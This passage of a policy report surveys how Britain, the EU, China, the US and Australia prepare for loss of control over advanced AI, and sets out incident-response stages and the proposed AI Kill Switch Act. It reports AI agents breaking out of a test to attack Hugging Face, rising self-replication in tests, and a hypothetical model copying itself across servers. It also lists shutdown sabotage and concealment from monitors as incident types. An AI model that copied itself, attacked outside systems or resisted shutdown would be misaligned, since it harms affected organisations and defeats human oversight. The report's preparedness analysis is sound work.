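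Critics answer that a promise is least reliable when keeping it would make a company lose its lead. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is an example. The Hindustan Times reports that two Democrats in the House of Representatives have criticised the Force on similar grounds. Lori Trahan says it lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Josh Gottheimer questions whether it will produce real protection or publicity.

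Trahan's point about durability also applies to the other White House measures. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next president could do the same to order 14409 and disband the Force. The accord could end sooner, since any of the six companies can stop complying without breaking a law. It also doesn't cover developers that never signed, including the Chinese ones.

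Some AI companies have asked Washington for binding rules, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Members of Congress have their own proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which is meant for emergencies. The Force could narrow the disagreement without a general law on AI by recommending that Congress make incident reports compulsory. Such a rule would require developers to tell the government if, for example, a model had broken into outside systems, but the government would still need separate authority to make them shut the model down.

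## What the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and others have set up

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to take an AI model off the European market. No general law gives an American federal agency that power. The British government's AI testers are among the best in any government, but they can't compel a company to do anything. China has put AI in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Official documents in these places mention AGI or the loss of human control much more often than they explain what the government would do if either came about.

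### Britain's testers

In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI with goals its makers did not intend. It did not name any sign of progress that would make it act.

Two years later it founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to Negele and colleagues, AISI began with £100 million and was exempt from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. It recruited a team of leading researchers within three months, and in 2025 the government pledged another £240 million. By that year, at least 300 people at AISI and what was then its parent department were working on AI policy or monitoring the technology. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according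 to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a "strategic awareness team" that tracks indicators and warning signs, studies the main uncertainties about where AI is heading, and writes briefs for decision-makers. One AISI indicator directly relevant to loss of control is whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. AISI reported that the success rate in its tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

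None of these measurements obliges anyone to act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AISI's trends report was not intended to recommend policy. This probably helps the testers, since companies may share more with scientists than with a regulator. It also leaves ministers to decide what each result means after seeing it.

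They may have less time to do so than they did a year ago. The doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete fell from eight months to under five by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A trigger meant to give a year's warning should be set at 35% of the threshold if the doubling time is eight months, but at 19% if it is five months.

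AISI also has no legal right to the access it depends on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining advanced American models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption shows that a foreign government can halt Britain's monitoring even when the companies are willing to cooperate.

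Another possible weakness is that AISI's indicators might miss a new kind of AI. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) describes a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which identifies 15 emerging approaches that could shape the next generation of systems. The institute's researchers want a standing group of experts from several disciplines to assess AI for national security. The government's scenarios for 2030 already describe five possible futures, but they do not commit any department to a response.

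### The warning of November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that they believe AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

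The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the evidence behind the warning. On average, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work every day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. The directors think using AI to build new models could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

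They also worry about partial automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any errors these miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn about new abilities late. The directors acknowledge that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. Much of the evidence, as they also acknowledge, comes from the developers themselves, so AISI's warning is more useful as an expert judgement than as an independent measurement.

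Burnham responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, meets in Miami. Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

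- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit is not until November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, AI will be able to complete tasks about five times as long by then. Burnham himself accepts that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

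### Bills that would give Britain legal powers

As of autumn 2026, the British government had no frontier AI bill. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if public safety required it (ITPro, *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*). In October he announced that the government would look at adding AI incidents and near misses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as water and energy. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that this created "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services, which are more likely to suffer an incident than to cause one.

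Members of the House of Lords have tried to extend the same bill. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wants a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government opposes the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

A House of Commons committee has proposed a more complete arrangement, described in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, legal powers to access models, and powers to stop unsafe development. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend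 a service.

The division of labour makes sense because AISI could keep its scientific relationship with companies while another body took the unpopular decisions. But the regulator would need to hire its own technical staff, who are scarce, or rely on AISI's. The plan also depends on ministers setting thresholds, which no British government has yet done.

In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban superintelligence and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, and that the government rejected it as the wrong approach. The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13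 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links this bill and a similar one in the United States to growing fears that AI will escape human control.

According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about intelligence, but it is hard to turn into a test because an evaluator can't safely find out whether a model could defeat the British government. The ban would therefore depend on the precursors, and someone would still have to choose an indicator for them.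 The wording might also cover AI that already exists. In November, the work and pensions ministry had to take some services offline because of an attack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. A court would have to decide whether the tools had made an authority "ineffective" and whether the damage was serious enough.

### The European Union's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a much broader category than AGI that includes the models behind ordinary chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above the training-compute threshold discussed earlier. Developers have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the Act, it can:

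- require documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary;
- require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk; and
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below the EU's compute threshold.

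Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese policy. The code covers four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. A developer that follows the code sorts its models into risk tiers by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the developer must estimate when its models might exceed the highest tier. It must also run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

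The estimates could be especially useful to a government preparing for transformative AI. If three developers told the Commission that they expected to pass their top tier within nine months, officials would have reason to prepare before any test result came in. But each company defines its own tiers, so the estimates might not be comparable, and a company could postpone its estimated date by making its top tier harder to reach.

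The code also gives developers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California usually allows 15 days. Reporting an incident under the code does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission's weakness is staffing. Its AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of AISI's initial funding, although it covers 27 countries and has far greater powers. Its hiring and pay rules are also less flexible than AISI's, which makes it harder to recruit technical experts quickly. Negele and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that its team was too small to keep all the EU institutions informed about frontier AI, let alone national governments. The office has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with member states.

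France has combined several existing bodies into a national institute for evaluating AI, which works on national security. Critics mentioned in the same study worry that it lacks AISI's stable budget and that its members may compete with each other. Germany had no equivalent body, only AI units spread across ministries and agencies. A warning about a military use of AI might therefore reach the French or German government without reaching the officials who can restrict the model.

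The power to withdraw a model also has a practical limit, because the threat is most credible before the model is widely used. If European hospitals and companies came to depend on an American model, withdrawing it would hurt them at once, and they might not have a European model good enough to replace it. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones in late 2025.

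### The proposal for a European AGI plan

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in a 2025 speech that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected this in 2026. The AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission has adopted, anticipates that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI that matches human capabilities on complex and varied tasks.

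Negele and colleagues argue that Europe's policies do not reflect this expectation. They consider it plausible that AGI, which they define by economically useful cognitive work, will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They judge Europe's preparedness by whether its governments can follow frontier AI, whether it has enough computing power, talent and other assets to influence events, and whether its strategies fit together. They find serious gaps in all three. If present trends continue, they expect Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

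Their study, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published in December 2025, recommends that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report". The report would answer three questions:

1. How can Europe gain economically from AGI and remain sovereign?
2. How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change?
3. How can it strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity?

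A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would run a small team of experts and be free to reach independent conclusions. The model is the 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Negele and colleagues explain that the lead author would present the findings to the European Council, where national leaders meet, so that diplomacy could proceed alongside the analysis. The Commission could not carry out an AGI plan without national governments, because defence, taxes and welfare are largely their responsibility.

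A report on AGI would not by itself prepare the EU. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. If an AGI report appeared in mid-2027 and led to a law that took as long, the law would take full effect in late 2032, more than a quarter of the way through the 2030–2040 window. The report would be most useful if it recommended measures that need no new law, such as hiring more staff for the AI Office or agreeing which official takes charge in a crisis. It could also prevent expensive mistakes, since the EU has several AI strategies that were not designed with AGI in mind.

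### China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security", along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

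China's emergency system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. China has used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics, so officials already know their responsibilities and how to mobilise resources. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

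The instruments differ a great deal in legal force and in how they treat catastrophes, as Zhang and colleagues set out.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before release to the public, mostly concerned with content, discrimination and reliability |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Adopted national plan | AI security incidents as a class of emergency |
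| Basic security requirements (2025) | Recommended standard | 31 categories of risk, with numerical thresholds for tests |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Non-binding | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, misuse of open models |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Voluntary, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "Yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release |

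The framework from China's TC260 standards committee grades AI risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. The 2025 update added preventing loss of control as a governance principle. A regulator could base a threshold on the intelligence grade, but the framework is only guidance for future rules. The assessment required before a model's release checks, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", but a model could pass it and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

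The severity levels in TC260's guidelines classify incidents that are already under way, whereas a capability test can show that an incident has become possible. Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap by requiring frontier developers to adopt safety policies like those of American companies. In the prevention phase, each developer would announce which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do at each threshold. In the monitoring phase, it would run the tests at set intervals. They argue that this would suit the existing system, and that the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard show that Chinese regulators are willing to set such requirements. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release.

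China's practice of publishing models makes the last phases of this system harder to carry out. The TC260 guidelines are written for companies that provide AI services, which can switch those services off. But once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, neither the developer nor the government can reliably recall it. For China, which produces most of the leading open-weight models, testing before release is therefore more important than the emergency plan's emphasis on response suggests.

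### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to start a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

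In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said work with China on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He was about to travel to Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi planned to advance the dialogue at a regional summit on 18 and 19 November (UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). His remarks do not show that the exchange promised by November had taken place.

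The incident channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on little else. In July about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether the American government was responsible, and a prompt warning could have kept it from retaliating for an accident.

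But the US government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and American companies have no general federal duty to report them. Incidents can also take time to detect. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several days before anyone noticed. The two governments also need to agree on what counts as a "serious incident", and each may hesitate to report one that reveals how advanced its country's models are.

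The dialogue is much less ambitious than Plan A, which proposes that the two countries locate each other's chips and delay superintelligence together. Nothing announced so far commits either country to slow down or to let the other inspect its data centres. Exchanging test methods could still help, because inspectors could verify a future limit on capabilities only if both countries measured those capabilities in the same way.

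### Australia and smaller AI powers

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns each type of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating body and a national plan, but it has no separate category for AI. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which would put the cybersecurity minister in charge.

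The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI model that coached someone through making a biological weapon would affect none of these. Health officials and the model's developer would need to be involved at once, but the cyber plan might bring in the wrong people. Grundy and Sadler want AI to be an explicit category with its own crisis plan, and want the law on critical infrastructure to cover the data centres that run advanced AI.

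The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins to computer systems, which cyber teams are equipped to handle, so there is good reason to keep those teams involved. But their skills do not help with biological misuse or with a model that copies itself to computers its operators rent legitimately. Adding a new category would take little effort. It could cause arguments over who leads when an incident fits two plans, but an exercise could settle most of them in advance.

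Singapore has brought researchers from many countries together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The United Arab Emirates has invested in computing power, partly to reduce its dependence on oil, and Negele and colleagues cite reports that several of its leaders believe firmly in AGI. Both efforts may prove useful, but neither is a plan for what the government would do when AGI arrives.

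### How the arrangements compare

A blank cell in the table means no known provision. The last column covers the period after AGI or transformative AI arrives. It is nearly empty partly because governments handle jobs and taxes elsewhere, as Britain does through separate economic units.

| Government | Document or arrangement | Legal status | Indicator used | Who decides | Provision for the period after |
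|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 | Law, expires 31 December 2027 | Forecasts, with no set value | Pentagon leaders | Military use and foreign threats |
| United States | Order 14409 | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Classified cyber benchmark | Director of the NSA | |
| United Kingdom | National AI Strategy (2021) | Policy statement | | | |
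| United Kingdom | AISI's testing | No statutory powers | AISI's test results, with no set value | Ministers | |
| European Union | AI Act | Binding law | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | European Commission | |
| European Union | Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Capability tiers | Each developer, subject to the Commission's powers | |
| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan | Policy plan | | | |
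| China | National Emergency Response Plan | Adopted national plan | | | |
| China | TC260's emergency guidelines | Guidance | Four levels of incident severity | | Recovery from an incident only |
| Australia | National AI Plan | Policy plan | | Lead minister for the hazard | |
| United States and China | Dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between leaders | "Serious incidents" | Each government | |

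## Responding to an AI emergency

California, New York and the EU require AI developers to report serious incidents, but reporting an incident doesn't stop it. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, points out that the US has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examines how governments and companies would detect, escalate and contain a loss of control over AI, and finds gaps at every stage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds a recovery stage and notes that the stages closely follow the standard American guide to handling cyber incidents. Governments can therefore use this existing sequence, but they still need to decide who acts at each stage and with what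 powers.

Suppose an American company finds copies of its newest model running in three countries on servers it doesn't control. On the same day, part of a power grid fails, and nobody knows whether the two events are connected.

### Detection

The company would probably be the first to notice the copies. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and that outsiders do little checking. If anyone can download and modify a model, there may be no monitoring at all.

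In an ordinary cyberattack, the victim finds stolen data or locked files and can call a national cyber agency. In this example, the grid operator sees a fault and the AI company sees unauthorised copies, and neither has an obvious reason to call the other. No general federal law would require the company to report what it had found. Unless lives were in imminent danger, California's law could allow it 15 days to report and New York's 72 hours. If the number of copies started at one and doubled daily, there would be 8 after 72 hours and almost 33,000 after 15 days. That rate is made up, but it shows why these deadlines may be too long for an emergency.

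Tracing an attack to its source also takes time. According to OpenAI's incident report and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Employees could raise the alarm sooner. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which staff at an AI company fear that its new system threatens national security but don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee since May 2025.

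### Deciding that it is an emergency

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. Cyber agencies do have severity scales, such as the one Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses to grade incidents up to "national cyber emergency". POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review fell into the top three categories. The grades depend mainly on the harm an attack does or threatens, so an AI model that has copied itself but damaged nothing might get a low grade, even though it is easiest to stop at that stage.

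The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale designed for this problem. At Level 2, worrying behaviour appears in isolated incidents. At Level 3, it recurs in a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people have lost the means of control and corrective measures don't work. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents from summer 2026 at Level 2.

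This scale would give officials a common vocabulary, but it measures both how often something happens and how bad it is. A single incident that blacked out a city would be "isolated", as at Level 2, and harmful, as at Level 4. A government using the scale would need to specify which criterion takes priority and assign an action to each level.

Officials grading an emergency would also need to agree on what counts as loss of control. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions include failures already happening in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI. A government using the broadest definition would declare emergencies very often, and one using the narrowest might declare its first too late. A provisional declaration that expires after, say, three days would let officials respond to an event such as a blackout before they know whether copies of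 an AI caused it.

In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency, but no law names an official responsible for recognising one caused by AI. In Britain, ministers would make the decision, advised by the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. China's national emergency plan includes AI incidents.

### Escalation

After a large cyberattack on the United States, the FBI leads the investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims protect and restore their systems. An AI emergency could involve both agencies, along with the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force could coordinate these agencies, but it has published no plan for doing so.

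Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. They recommended an AI emergency response unit, a clear division of responsibilities, and plans that include triggers and that officials practise in regular drills. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation, so one company might call the White House about an incident that another would leave to its security team.

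Escalation across borders is harder. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help if one of the three countries is China, but the other two would need different arrangements. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends drafting agreements in advance, as governments do in arms control and finance, because leaders have no time to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. A short agreement on whom to call and which records to preserve would be easier to draft than a treaty on shutting down data centres.

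### Containment

A developer can switch off its own service, and cloud providers can remove copies of its model from their servers. The European Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, which cuts off customers there but doesn't help locate copies on unknown computers. American officials have no general power to order any of these steps.

Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but perhaps insufficient, especially if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher argues that the response should also depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting human control. If it isn't, the trouble may come from many systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and disconnecting them from one another may end it. He proposes three classes of response, with measures for each kind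 of incident.

| Class | AI resists human control | Systems fail without resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against them | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and computing, in coordination with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national limits on networks and computing |
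| 2 | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries |

"Circuit breakers" suit the accidental cases. They act automatically and can be reset quickly, like a halt in stock-market trading. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce them now without losing much political support. Measures against an AI that resists need deliberate decisions by people with authority over national security.

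In the first hours, officials may not know which kind of incident they face. A quick reset is sensible after an accident, but it could restore a hostile system's access. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax containment, since a contained system might leave dormant copies behind. If responders removed 95% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every day, there would be as many as before in a little over four days. But keeping networks shut until every copy is gone could do more harm than the AI, particularly if the copies were harmless.

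### Public communication

After a flood, officials know to tell people to boil their water and stay off the bridge. In an AI emergency, they might have to warn people about a service that still seems to work, before anyone knows what caused the problem. In the forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker asks who would speak to the public when false messages fill their feeds. No American or British law assigns that job specifically for AI emergencies.

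The American government got some practice in November 2026, when outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had concluded that the outages were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Vice President Vance said he didn't see a crisis coming but that the government had to "be prepared for everything". Ruling out an attack can calm people, but officials lose trust if the investigation later proves wrong. In the example, officials would do better to use their first statement to separate what they know about the blackout from what they know about the copies, and to say when they will next report.

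### Recovery

Power companies and banks have plans for restoring service after ordinary cyberattacks. After an AI emergency, they would also need to know whether the restored systems can safely use AI again. TechTarget reports that some companies already add provisions like a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. A hospital that depends on a suspended model would still need another model, an older version or staff who can do the work without it.

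American disaster aid might not suit an AI emergency either. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An AI-caused blackout that involved none of these might qualify only as an "emergency", which normally brings more limited aid.

Gruetzemacher wants governments to judge a recovery by its speed and by whether legitimate government survives and people remain free to choose what happens next. To judge this, they need to learn what went wrong. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a regime in which an agency could coordinate emergency containment and then demand the access it needs to investigate. At present, investigators might be able to examine the model involved only if the company agrees.

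### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would fill part of the gap at the containment stage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year would have to keep the ability to shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the secretary of homeland security within 15 days of learning about it.

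A covered incident is one of four things, outside structured testing:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

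The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, and notify users where practicable.

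The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The $20 million maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. But a company earning $50 billion a year from its model takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy an order and still keep most of its revenue. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

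The bill does not clearly cover an incident that starts in a test and then reaches outside systems. Broadband Breakfast calls this an open question, since the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The testing exclusion arguably would not apply, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and an agent attacking another company has left it. But the bill could still exclude an unreleased model because the company has not offered it to others. That is a serious weakness, since companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

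An emergency order also requires a finding that an incident *has occurred*. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording would allow earlier action but require more trust in the secretary's forecast.

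On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will have to be reintroduced. In September the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to equip their systems with a way for people to shut them down.

### Emergency powers for Britain

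In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. The proposals would let officials compel AI companies to share information, direct what the companies do during a crisis, and restrict public access to their models. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises.

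The centre models its framework on Britain's approach to biological security, with four aims: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Gevao writes that the centre also wants a national AI security strategy and wants leading AI companies to take part in readiness tests. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the proposals, told TIME that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything".

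Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. They could try to use it against an AI company, but they would have to draft the rules during the crisis, and the people able to carry them out might be in California. The centre's plan, which is still only a proposal, would settle the powers beforehand. It avoids regulating the models themselves and accepts that more dangerous models may be in wide use than the government would like. That makes the plan easier to combine with a policy of attracting AI companies, but it relies more on the emergency response to limit the harm.

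### Should governments have these powers in advance?

The main argument for standing emergency powers is speed. A legislature can't write a good law in the hours available, and officials without clear authority may wait too long or improvise. The American government has already made Anthropic suspend access to a model without any published threshold for doing so. A law that defines which incidents justify intervention and allows court challenges could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them.

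Officials could abuse security powers to punish critics. On 27 August 2026, a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The judge found that the Pentagon was retaliating for the company's insistence on limits to military and surveillance uses of its models, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). The ruling was open to appeal.

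The Kill Switch Act would give a hostile secretary considerable discretion. Almost any AI system sometimes pursues a goal its developer did not intend, so the secretary could probably find a covered incident at most large companies. The secretary would have to respond proportionately and report to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, the secretary could take five days to answer, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders. If orders lapsed after a week unless a judge renewed them, the government could still respond quickly, but a secretary would find it much harder to impose a long punitive shutdown.

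An official acting honestly could also issue a mistaken order. Suppose suspending a widely used model costs its customers $50 million a day. If a mistaken order lasted the full seven days that reconsideration can take, it would cost them $350 million, more than three times the bill's damage threshold for an incident. The bill reduces this risk by encouraging graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. It also directs the secretary to consider whether the required measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

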